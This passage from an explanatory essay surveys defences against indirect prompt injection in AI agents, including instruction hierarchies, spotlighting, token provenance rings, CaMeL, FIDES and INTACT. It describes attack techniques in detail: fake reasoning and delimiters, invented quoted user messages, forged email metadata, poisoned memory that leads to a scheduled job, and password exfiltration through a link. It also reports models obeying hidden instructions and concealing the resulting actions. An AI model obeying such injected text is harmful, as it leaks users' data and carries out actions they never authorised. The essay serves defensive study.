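The model may use content at the bottom level as information, but it should not follow instructions in that content unless someone with authority has delegated authority to it. The supplier's PDF belongs at that level, even though the worker attached it.

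OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow these rules. The model learns the ranking in training, but that alone does not stop it from treating a tool result as a command. Ye and colleagues found that the ranking often fails when outside text sounds as if it came from a more privileged role.

### Marks around outside text

A role tag covers a whole message, but developers often put an instruction and outside text in the same message, for example when they ask a model to classify a customer's comment. Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, marks the outside text. The developer can put delimiters around it, insert a special character between its words, or encode it so that it no longer looks like ordinary language. In the prompt, the developer then explains the marks and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

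StruQ, short for "structured queries", also changes the model. Its software puts the instruction and the data in separate sections, divided by reserved tokens, and deletes those tokens from the data so that an attacker cannot forge a boundary. StruQ then trains the model on examples where the data section contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. A later method, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer a good answer over one that obeys the injected instruction.

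More recent tests give mixed results for these older ideas. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) compared several defences on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. On one set of attacks, delimiters reduced the success rate only from 24.1% to 22.4%, while SecAlign reduced it to 6.9%. On another set, about maths tutoring, delimiters reduced it from 17.2% to 4.1% and SecAlign reduced it to zero.

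Spotlighting also depends on the model following the developer's explanation of the marks. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models, including one that told the model not to follow instructions inside quoted text. The prompts changed how readily the models refused requests more than how well they distinguished harmful requests from safe ones. The study did not measure how often prompt injection succeeded, but a developer who adds a stern warning should still check whether the model has become better at recognising attacks or just more reluctant to help.

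### A signal in every token

Zhang and colleagues argue that delimiters and StruQ leave too much to the model's judgment. In their design, the application gives every token a number, called a ring, that records where the token came from.

| Ring | Source | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer or operator | Sets the rules |
| 1 | The model's earlier output | The model can build on it |
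| 2 | The user, and other content the application permits | Guides the task and provides material for it |
| 3 | Untrusted outside content | Has no authority |

The application assigns rings by source and does not inspect the content. The model then uses the ring in two places.

The first is the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. For token *i* in ring *r*ᵢ, the model adds a second embedding for the ring:

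*x*ᵢ = *E*_token(*i*) + *α* × *E*_ring(*r*ᵢ)

The number *α* sets the strength of the ring signal. It starts at 0.1, and training can raise it, because a later step that rescales the embeddings might otherwise make the signal too weak.

The second is attention, the process by which each token draws information from earlier ones. A model normally scores each pair of tokens by comparing their content. Zhang and colleagues add a term that depends only on the two rings:

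score(*i*, *j*) = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

Here *q*ᵢ is a list of numbers describing the information relevant to token *i*, *k*ⱼ is a list describing the information in token *j*, and *d* is the length of each list. *B* is a table with 16 entries. Two start as large negative numbers, which apply when the model's own output or a ring 2 token attends to ring 3, and the rest start at zero. A value of −5, for example, would cut an untrusted token's weight to less than 1% of its previous size, before the model rescales all the weights. Suppressing attention from ring 2 to ring 3 closes an indirect route, in which information from the attacker's text passes into the user's tokens and from there into the model's output.

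The first of two training stages uses about 105,000 ordinary conversations, academic questions, maths problems and programming tasks with ring labels attached. The second uses 60,200 further examples, of which 24,079 contain an injected instruction that the model is trained to ignore.

The researchers tested the method on four open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. The results for Llama 3 8B include a comparison model that had the injection training but no rings:

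| Attack success rate | Attacks like those in training | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Injection training without rings | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Injection training with rings | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training alone was enough against familiar attacks, and the rings helped mainly on the three unfamiliar sets. The gap was largest for Mistral 7B, where the success rate on PI-Attack was 17.8% without rings and 0.03% with them. The embeddings did little without the attention term. When the researchers switched it off in the finished Llama model, attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, far more often than against the original model.

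The defence made answers to everyday requests modestly worse. An AI judge compared the original and modified models' answers to 805 open-ended prompts, with 50% meaning equal quality. The modified Llama scored 48.8% and the modified Mistral 42.7%. Without the first stage of training, Llama scored only 28.7%, although it resisted attacks about as well.

The way the researchers labelled their examples is a more serious limitation. They inserted each injection into permitted ring 2 text and labelled only the injection as ring 3, both in training and in the test on familiar attacks. A real application could not identify which sentence in the supplier's PDF was the attack. It would have to put the whole file in ring 3, and the model would then ignore the prices almost entirely too.

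Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design suppresses legitimate ring 3 content as strongly as it suppresses attacks. They suggest separate rings for trusted and untrusted documents, or milder suppression combined with a detector. But someone would have to decide which documents to trust, and a detector would bring back the content inspection that the rings were meant to avoid.

### Pasted text and the user's authority

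Ring 2 holds whatever the user enters directly. The supplier's terms would go into ring 3 if the worker's agent fetched them. If the worker pasted them in instead, an application that labels text by channel would put them in ring 2 with the worker's request, and the attention term would not suppress them. Pasting would therefore remove the label's protection even if the worker had not read the terms. Zhang and colleagues don't cover this case because they assume that attacks arrive through content the application retrieves.

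A gate can therefore let in fewer malicious items while making the model more likely to obey each one. In the earlier calculation, if pasting made the model 50% likely to obey an attack instead of 5%, the risk for the user who catches one attack in ten would rise from 4.4% to 36%. That is still below the 63% risk with software that admits everything when the model is 5% likely to obey each attack, but the gate would lose much of its benefit.

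A better label would record how the text entered the message. Chat software can usually tell pasting from typing and could mark what was pasted, much as Claude Code now does with longer pastes. Panthi and colleagues' results suggest that models use such markers well, at least when nobody is attacking them.

The marker should show that text was pasted without implying that it is hostile, because people also paste their own notes and saved prompts. A worker who pastes a checklist they wrote wants the agent to follow it. They could authorize the agent to do so by typing a sentence such as "follow these steps", and the software could still record that the steps came from the clipboard.

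### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's rule is that when a user pastes outside text without marking it, the model should try to infer where that text begins and ends, then treat it as if it were in quotation marks. This matters most when the user may not have noticed an instruction in the text, or when following it could do something irreversible. The model should then ask before following it, if it can.

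OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who pastes an article about productivity and asks for an email summarising it for colleagues. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them. In the recommended answer, the assistant drafts the email, points out the instruction and asks whether the user wants it followed. That question is much more informative than a routine approval prompt because it includes the exact sentence. Even so, Teague's students reportedly said yes to a question of this kind.

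Attachments have no authority by default, but a request can give them some. When a user asks a programming agent to add a feature, OpenAI expects the agent to follow the project's instruction files. OpenAI considers such a file in the current folder more trustworthy than a stray text file among the user's downloads, and tells the model not to trust a random web page at all. This authority can also be limited. In one example, a developer lets a customer's saved preferences control only the style of the answers, so the assistant uses the customer's favourite closing line but ignores a demand for free shipping.

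Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes a similar position. It distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude acts on, from "conversational inputs" such as documents, search results and tool results, whether a user shared them or Claude found them. Claude should treat instructions in these inputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should consider that the email contains them when deciding how to carry out the user's request.

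Neither company, then, treats sharing a document as endorsing its contents. OpenAI says more about what to do when it is unclear where the document begins and ends, whereas Anthropic's passage on shared content gives no method for finding those boundaries.

Anthropic says Claude should be wary of giving more than user-level trust to unverified text in a user's message that claims to come from Anthropic or from the operator, the business that deploys Claude. Claude can be less wary if the text only asks for more caution. This stops a stranger from gaining an operator's powers through text that a user pastes. It does not protect the worker's contracts, because the worker already has the authority to send them.

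Such rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a model can break them. The companies also revise these rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update to the Model Spec on August 18, though the summary of changes does not mention untrusted text.

### Seven chatbots and a Word file

A small test from 2025 showed how much services differed in practice. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, put one instruction in the middle of an ordinary Word document, uploaded it through each service's normal website and asked for a summary. The instruction was in plain view, so a person who read the whole document could have found it. The researchers tried four attacks:

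- replacing the summary with a false error message
- replacing it with an unrelated sentence
- sending the user to a website
- describing the document as outdated and useless

Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four, while ChatGPT 4o and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all four. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the first two and followed the others. Perplexity failed only on the negative description, the hardest attack for a user to notice, since a summary can legitimately criticise a document.

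In a further test, Lian and colleagues told Grok 3 a password and then uploaded a file containing a request for any secrets from the conversation. Grok put the password into a link and recommended that the user visit it. The request in the file had led Grok to use something the user had typed earlier for another purpose.

The main results are 28 pass-or-fail entries, 15 of them successful attacks, and no success rates are given. Kimi sometimes answered identical tests differently, so a single entry can mislead. The attack wording was also crude, and all of these models are now more than a year old. The test is good evidence that uploading a file did not reliably separate it from the user's request in 2025, but weak evidence about today's services.

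### A public competition

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a much larger test. In a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. The scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

Participants saw the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to cause. They could write text only in a fixed place, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, they had to make the agent carry out the action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the final answer. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

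Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios in the main results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

These low rates are less reassuring because attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 139 attempts at 0.5%, or eight at 8.5%. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas. But real attackers rarely know the whole conversation and the names of the agent's tools, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

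The 5% chance of obedience used in the earlier calculation lies between the two extremes of these figures. If the chance were 0.5%, the risk would be 9.5% for software that admits everything and 0.45% for the user who catches one attack in ten. If it were 8.5%, the risks would be 82% and 7.4%. A more resistant model lowers the risk with or without a gate, and the gate still helps as long as it does not lead the model to trust admitted content more.

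Newer models appear to resist attacks better. When the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on the later Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time in the Trajectory Labs test of Anthropic's latest models, but that test used different scenarios and attackers, so it does not measure progress since the competition.

### Attackers who know the defence

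Many of the competition's best attacks imitated labels. The most successful strategy, writing fake reasoning in the style of the model's own thoughts, worked in 4.3% of the attempts that used it. Fake delimiters and fake user messages were among the strategies that transferred best between models. This fits Ye and colleagues' findings. StruQ's filter can delete its reserved tokens from a document, but a model may still respond to text that resembles a boundary.

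A defence that looks perfect can also fail against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to that particular defence. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which such attacks easily got past defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%.

Zhang and colleagues tested their own design against two automated attacks with full access to the model's internals. The attacks succeeded 1.4% and 1.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% and 48.4% against the undefended model. (The paper's text gives 0.9% for the second attack, but its table gives 1.6%.) The researchers point out that an attacker cannot change a token's ring by rewording the text. This is an advantage over labels made of text, though the evidence comes from one small model and two attack methods that the researchers chose themselves.

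An attacker could instead use a web page to persuade visitors to paste the text into their assistant, as in ClickFix. This would move the text from ring 3 to ring 2 without the attacker having to defeat the model. Neither automated attack covers this route, since both assume that the application has labelled the text correctly.

### What the user delegated

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes a deeper problem that would remain even if the labels were correct. In its example, an email requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The claim may be false, but an agent that ignores all such claims would also reject genuine approvals. Whether the agent should pay depends on who approved the refund and what the user has authorised the agent to do.

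Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, from sharing information to taking actions. The theory judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, which cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the conditions for sharing it. For an agent, the most important condition is delegation, or what the user has agreed to let it do.

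A test of the limits of attack detectors used 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed authority, for example by stating that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply. The other made a neutral request, such as saying an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59 at distinguishing the emails, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

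The detectors were unlikely to succeed in this test because they check for typical injection language, which neither version contained, and their only input was the email. In both versions, a reply is wrong if the user asked for a summary and right if the user asked the assistant to confirm receipt. The result shows that a detector needs the user's request as input, but it doesn't show that an email's origin is useless.

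A test with the same emails showed a problem with training models to resist injections. When asked only for a summary, an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B wrongly replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, while the SecAlign version of the model replied to 88.2%. In a separate test with 4,300 injections written by people, neither model sent anything, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of the attacks to the user, compared with 89.8% for ordinary Llama. Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text may also make it less likely to mention them.

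Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write and revise attack emails against an assistant based on the same model. In 150 scenarios where the user had not authorised a reply, the success rate rose from 0.67% for the original emails to 96.7%. The attacker most often invented an earlier message from the user and placed it in the quoted part of the email thread. Without further changes, the best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

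They argue that, in general, no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose two situations look identical to the agent. In one, the department head approved the refund, and in the other, an attacker invented the approval. Because the agent can't tell them apart, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore refuses genuine refunds with probability 1 − *p* and pays false ones with probability *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1 however capable the model is.

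The proof applies only when the agent cannot tell the situations apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the agent can verify. Origin labels are one way to verify a claim. The agent could detect the invented user message if it could see that the whole thread, including the quotation, came from outside. It could then compare the quotation with a record of what the user actually wrote. This attack, the most successful in the experiment, therefore strengthens the case for reliable labels, provided the model cannot mistake quoted words for the user's own.

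Clear delegation also helps. In another experiment, a colleague's email combined an authorised internal task with an unauthorised message to an outside contact. GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Both rates fell to zero when the user had said that outside messages needed approval, although GPT-5.2 still sent the message in 12% of cases. The worker could likewise tell the agent to email no one but the supplier during the price comparison.

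OpenAI proposes limiting the harm that a deceived agent can do when nobody can verify a claim in time. It compares the agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds and will sometimes believe a lie, so the company's software caps the amount. Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES apply such limits outside the model. Some false claims will still succeed under a cap, which may be tolerable for a travel refund but not for confidential contracts, which the worker cannot get back once the agent has sent them.

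## Origin labels enforced by software outside the model

CaMeL and FIDES use origin labels to limit what an agent can do. Ordinary code records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before the agent acts. An attacker who fools the model still has to get past this code, which does not interpret the attacker's text.

### The supplier's PDF in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL as dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task without reading outside content, and a quarantined model reads outside content but cannot use tools.

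Suppose the worker attaches the supplier's PDF and asks the agent to email a summary of the new prices to a manager. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program that opens the PDF, extracts the prices and emails a summary to the manager. It has not seen the PDF, so the hidden instruction cannot add a step.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, opens the PDF and labels its text as coming from outside.
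3. The quarantined model reads the text and returns the prices in the form the program expects, such as a list of products and amounts.
4. The interpreter passes the labels along. The prices and the summary inherit the PDF's label, while the manager's address keeps the label of the worker's request.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy checks the tool call. The policy is a Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

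The hidden instruction is to get contracts from the mailbox, but the program has no step that searches the mailbox. The quarantined model might still follow the instruction and return false prices or a strange summary, but it could not send anything itself.

Labels matter most when the program takes an important value from the file. If the worker had asked the agent to send the summary to the contact named in the price list, the address would carry the PDF's label, and a policy could block the message, but only if somebody had written a rule that checks the address's label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a CaMeL-style program that takes the recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted label, but the policy in the example checks only the subject and body, so the message still goes into the outgoing queue.

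Planning before reading also creates work for developers. The privileged model has to write code for each tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs a description of the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed these descriptions to complete a reasonable share of tasks, but calls writing them a modest, one-time job. *CaMeLoT* points out another limitation. CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, so a rule about the order of several calls does not fit easily into them.

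### How FIDES differs

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that does not fix the whole plan in advance. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then:

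- pass the variable to another tool without reading it
- ask an isolated model, which has no tools, to work on the contents and put the result in a new variable
- read the variable itself, which lowers the trust level of the conversation from then on

For the worker's request, the planner would have the isolated model summarise the PDF and would then pass the summary to the mail tool without reading any of the supplier's text.

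Some tasks require the planner to use information from untrusted data. For example, the worker might ask the agent to book a meeting if the supplier has requested one. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no and include that restriction in the label. A policy can then accept the answer, because an attacker who controls the answer can influence only whether the agent books the meeting. The meeting details would still be untrusted because they come from the supplier's email.

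Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One blocks important actions if untrusted data influenced the decision to take them. The other lets information go only to people who have permission to read it, so the agent could not send the contracts to an outside address even if an attacker had misled the planner.

### Security and unfinished tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, using GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policies turned off. With the policies turned on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

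Two choices in the study helped produce that result. The researchers marked as untrusted every data field that any AgentDojo attack used, so the labels could not miss an attack. They also discounted some attacks that the benchmark had recorded as successes, including those that changed text without altering the agent's plan. The misleading invoice summary that Barracuda found would be an attack of that kind.

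The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across the four areas, FIDES averaged 50%, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent and 42% for the ordinary agent under policies. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

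Better models cannot recover all the lost tasks, because FIDES blocks some of them by design. In many of the banking tasks, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked the resulting payment because the file was untrusted. A worker who asked an agent to follow the instructions on the supplier's form could run into the same refusal.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on a modified version of AgentDojo. In strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, CaMeL stopped every attack. But the protected agent completed only 36.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 86.5% for an unprotected agent.

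Ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the unprotected agent, so strict mode lost more than half of the tasks while adding little protection against such instructions. Its benefit came from stopping attacks that forge metadata, which succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence. However, the benchmark's injected instructions were not tailored to GPT-5.2, and attackers who adapt their wording may succeed more often.

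### Pasted text in a trusted request

CaMeL protects its plan from the PDF only if the PDF's text is kept out of the worker's request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as one of the design's three main gaps. If the worker pasted the supplier's terms into the chat, the privileged model would read them while writing the program, and an instruction in the terms could add a step to that program.

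FIDES also labels the user's messages as trusted by default, although developers can choose a different label. Pasting can therefore undo the protection. If the chat software marked the pasted passage, the system could send only the worker's typed words to the planner and put the passage in a variable labelled as clipboard text.

### Agents that run all day

Agents such as OpenClaw run continuously in the background, with access to their owner's messages, files and scheduled jobs. A hostile instruction can reach such an agent long before it has any effect. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) gives the example of an email that recommends a daily "health check" for the computer and includes an attacker's web address. The agent saves a summary of the email in its memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the check from that email, and it creates a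 scheduled job that contacts the attacker's address.

Maloyan and Namiot gave a model the saved note with OpenClaw's standard warning about outside content, and the model created the attacker's job in 19 of 20 trials.

The proposed defence labels each input with the channel it came through, the person who sent it and the device. Memories, files, skills and clipboard entries need labels too, and a summary inherits the labels of everything that went into it. The software also labels the text of the agent's own tool calls, so the agent cannot remove a label by rewording what it read. The software treats anything without a recorded origin as untrusted, unlike Windows with its Mark of the Web.

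Inputs that the owner installed carry the owner's label, so installing something amounts to endorsing it. This has the same weakness as trusting a folder, because owners rarely read everything they install. The right label for the clipboard is less clear when the owner has copied text from a web page that a stranger wrote.

A gate outside the model checks every action with lasting or external effects. It allows the action if all the contributing sources are trusted or the owner has approved that exact action, including its inputs, arguments and destination. Each approval expires, works only once and arrives through a separate channel that the model cannot write to.

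The researchers have built the decision software and shown that it blocks the scheduled job in a partial simulation of OpenClaw. They have not yet measured how many attacks the gate stops or how many harmless tasks it interrupts. Interruptions could be frequent, because the gate counts everything the model has seen during the session as a contributing source. Once the agent had read one outside email, almost any message it tried to send would need approval.

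### Where Android loses the origin

A label can also disappear before the agent sees the content. Many phone agents read the screen through Android's accessibility interface, which mainly supports tools such as screen readers. Ahn and Lee (2026), in *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, displayed a web page containing a frame from a second site. The browser tracked the origin of each part, but the accessibility interface identified only the app displaying them. An agent using this interface could identify text as coming from a news app, but not whether the newspaper or an advertiser had supplied it.

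Ahn and Lee then modified Android to record which apps an agent had read in the previous 60 seconds. If any of those apps was untrusted, the system withheld messages and other actions with side effects unless the user had confirmed them. Two small models chose the attacker's action in all 19 recorded attack trials, and the system withheld all 19 actions. It also withheld all 20 legitimate messages that the agent tried to send after reading the same content. In another test, it flagged a harmless task because the agent had read outside content during the previous task, less than a minute earlier.

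The problem is that the label described what the agent had recently read, not the data in the message. Legitimate tasks often need outside data. In AgentDojo, Ahn and Lee found that 44 of 81 sensitive values, such as recipients and amounts, appeared in the simulated environment but not in the user's request. In one task, the user asked the agent to invite the same people as in an earlier meeting, so the agent had to find their names in the calendar.

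A second prototype attached the origin to the selected text itself. It allowed text from an approved site and refused identical text from an unapproved one, which the app-level record could not have done. The prototype required a modified browser, which had no secure way to prove to Android that its origin records were genuine. The researchers also simulated the user's selection and approval.

### INTACT and the parts of a web page

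Similarly, websites often load scripts from advertisers and other companies, and the browser treats whatever those scripts write into the page as the site's own content. According to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026), Chrome's Agent Origin Sets would let such text through. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's usual method missed 58.7% of the page elements that outside companies had created or changed.

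As a page loads, Iqbal's system, INTACT, records which script created or modified each element, such as a link, button or paragraph. It narrows the search to one part of the page, then gives the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a log of the steps chosen so far, but no text from any other element. Separate software allows only actions that the element supports, so a paragraph cannot cause a click on a button elsewhere. This software also prompts the user before the agent acts on anything from a third party.

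Iqbal inserted attacks into 1,091 real pages and simulated an agent that an attacker had completely persuaded by telling the model to follow any instructions it found. A conventional planner that saw the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% led the model to propose a step that served the attack, and none could run without the user's consent. Most of these steps were clicks on a "Continue" button that the attacker had added. Many attacks were also meant to make the agent copy data from elsewhere on the page into the attacker's form, but INTACT's planner never did.

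The protection depends on the site's own content being trustworthy. If a shop's server delivers a hostile customer review, INTACT treats the review as the shop's content and does not prompt the user for consent. Showing elements separately would still keep the review from directing actions on the rest of the page.

This separation slows planning to a median of 83 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel could cut the time to about 12.5 seconds.

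An AI judge found 40 tasks (3.7%) for which only the conventional plan was suitable, but this probably understates the loss. The judge was the same model that wrote the plans, it was uncertain about roughly a third of them, and nobody carried them out. INTACT's planner also cannot compare values in different elements, so it could not find the cheapest product in a supplier's online catalogue.

### Asking about one use of the data

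A product could enforce origin labels and still let the worker choose which files the agent reads. Attaching a file would not raise trust in it. The software would label the PDF as sent by the supplier and attached by the worker, and keep that label on everything the agent derived from it.

The agent could then summarise the PDF and compare prices without asking. Suppose the worker next asks it to send an order, and the PDF contains a new address for orders. The software would pause and tell the worker that the address appears only in the supplier's PDF. If the worker approved, the agent could send that one order to that address. The PDF would stay untrusted, unlike a file that someone unblocks in Office, and the agent would need a new approval to send anything else there.

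Ahn and Lee express the underlying rule as a formula:

Allow(*a*) = SourceEligible(*a*) ∧ TaskAuthorized(*a*)

An action can proceed only if its data comes from an acceptable source and the user has authorised the action. A genuine price list from the supplier meets the first condition, but the agent cannot send it to a competitor without the user's authorisation. If the user has authorised a message to the manager, the agent cannot attach a file from an unacceptable source.

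Sometimes the software can avoid a yes-or-no question by asking the worker to choose the recipient from their contacts, as in Yee's security by designation. This would also give the worker a reason to notice that the new address was not among the supplier's saved details.

### Whether approval fatigue returns

The combined design would prompt the user far less often than an agent that requests approval for every action. In INTACT's test, 979 of the 1,091 harmless tasks needed no consent from the user. Of the 112 that did, 58 involved a cookie or privacy notice, and 22 involved one of the site's own web addresses, which INTACT had mistaken for a third party's.

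How often the user is asked would vary with the type of work. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by whether the agent needed to see outside data to decide what to do next. It did in 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks and about 43% of banking and Slack tasks. They expect FIDES with a perfect model to complete all the other tasks under its policies, so these shares roughly indicate how often a well-designed system might have to ask.

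Detailed prompts also become more practical when the software asks fewer questions. If it asked about only one action in ten, the best prompt in the invoice study by Hossain and colleagues would take less than six minutes a day, down from the 55 estimated earlier.

But nearly all of INTACT's consent requests would still come from harmless tasks. Suppose one page in 1,000 contained an attack like those in Iqbal's test. Over 1,000 tasks, INTACT would ask for consent in about 103 harmless tasks and, on average, 0.13 attacks, so about one request in 800 would involve an attack. Dangerous requests were also rare in Anthropic's study, and the testers approved most of them.

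In the earlier calculation, a user who chose what the agent read and caught one attack in ten had a 4.4% risk. Suppose every attack that fooled the model then led to an approval request:

| What happens to the malicious request | Risk of at least one success |
|---|---|
| The agent acts without asking | 4.4% |
| The user approves 86%, as Anthropic's testers did | 3.8% |
| The user approves 24%, as with the best prompt in the invoice study | 1.1% |
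| The software refuses without asking | 0% for actions the policy covers |

Asking for approval therefore adds little protection unless the prompt helps people recognise the problem. For the most harmful actions, such as sending contracts to an address taken from a PDF, the software should refuse and let the worker send the message by hand if necessary.

The attacker must not be able to influence the permission prompt either. Choi and colleagues attacked three programming agents that ask for permission before adding an outsider's code to a project. False data led each agent to conclude that it had already reviewed the code, so the explanation it showed the user made the change look safe. The prompt should therefore be based on the recorded labels and the exact action, not on the model's account of what it has done. Maloyan and Namiot would show the owner the action's full details, but they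 acknowledge that people may make mistakes when those details are long.

### Forged metadata

The attacks that Choi and colleagues tested can work without giving the agent an instruction. Agents often receive an email's sender, subject and body together as structured text. An attacker who controls only the body can write text in it that resembles another email record with a different sender. The mail software treats this text as part of the body, but the model may read it as a genuine message from a colleague. The agent then carries out the user's task with false information about who supplied the data.

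Forged data gets past defences that look only for hostile instructions. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all 108 forged-data attacks. Another check, which compares the agent's actions with the user's request, sent 14 of the attacks to a person for review but identified the real cause in only one. A reviewer who investigated the stated reason in the other 13 might have found nothing wrong and approved the action.

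Enforced labels can stop such attacks because the software records the real sender separately from the message. But the software has to preserve the labels at every step. In its normal mode, CaMeL let 23.1% of the attacks succeed because of a programming error. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's output, the software dropped the label, so the policy no longer treated the value as untrusted. This is like extracting a file from an archive without copying the archive's Mark of the Web to it. Choi and colleagues reported the error to CaMeL's developers.

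Policies can have gaps even when the software works correctly. Choi and colleagues also tested Progent, a system that restricts tool calls with written policies. It kept task completion at 81.4% but let 22.2% of the attacks through. More detailed policies could block more attacks, but someone would have to anticipate how each tool might use each kind of data. A company with a few standard workflows could reasonably do this, but it would be much harder for the developer of a general assistant that connects to services the developer has never seen.

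### False content without an instruction

A document can mislead an agent even if every label is correct. Suppose the supplier's PDF falsely states that a rival has stopped making a part. The agent includes the claim in its summary and emails the summary to the manager, as the worker requested. The software correctly labels the claim as coming from the supplier, and the policy allows the email, but the manager may still make a bad decision.

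In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) tested 19 models on 60 such cases, including fake charities, false health information and useless products. Each model had to decide whether to include a document in a summary for its user. The models included the misleading document in 61.7% to 98.3% of cases.

Information about the source helped considerably. When the researcher added a critical assessment of the source, the rates fell to between 0% and 50%, and adding a fact-check as well reduced them to between 0% and 31.7%. But the researcher wrote accurate warnings for these particular documents, and every document in the test was misleading. The test did not measure how often the models would reject honest documents, or how well they would do with software-written warnings. The models are also more than a year old.

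An ordinary origin label contains much less information than these assessments. It cannot show whether the supplier's claim about a rival is true, but it can show that the claim came only from the supplier. This is useful if the summary passes that fact on to the manager, who is more likely to check the claim after reading "the supplier says its rival has stopped making the part" than after reading "the rival has stopped making the part".

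### Comparing the three designs

| | Human gate | Labels that the model reads | Labels that software enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Keeps out content the user has not selected, but covers little once the user connects a whole mailbox | Can affect both actions and answers, wherever the application labels text correctly | Covers the tool calls and data transfers in the policy, but not false statements in an answer |
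| **Failure mode** | The user admits a file with hidden or persuasive text | The model ignores the label or accepts a forged one | The software loses a label, the policy has a gap or the user approves a harmful use |
| **User effort** | The user selects each item | None | The user answers occasional questions and finishes some tasks by hand |
| **Kind of guarantee** | Unselected content stays out, but there is no guarantee about selected content | A lower attack success rate in tests, which new attacks may raise again | The policy holds even if an attacker fools the model, provided that the labels and the software are correct |
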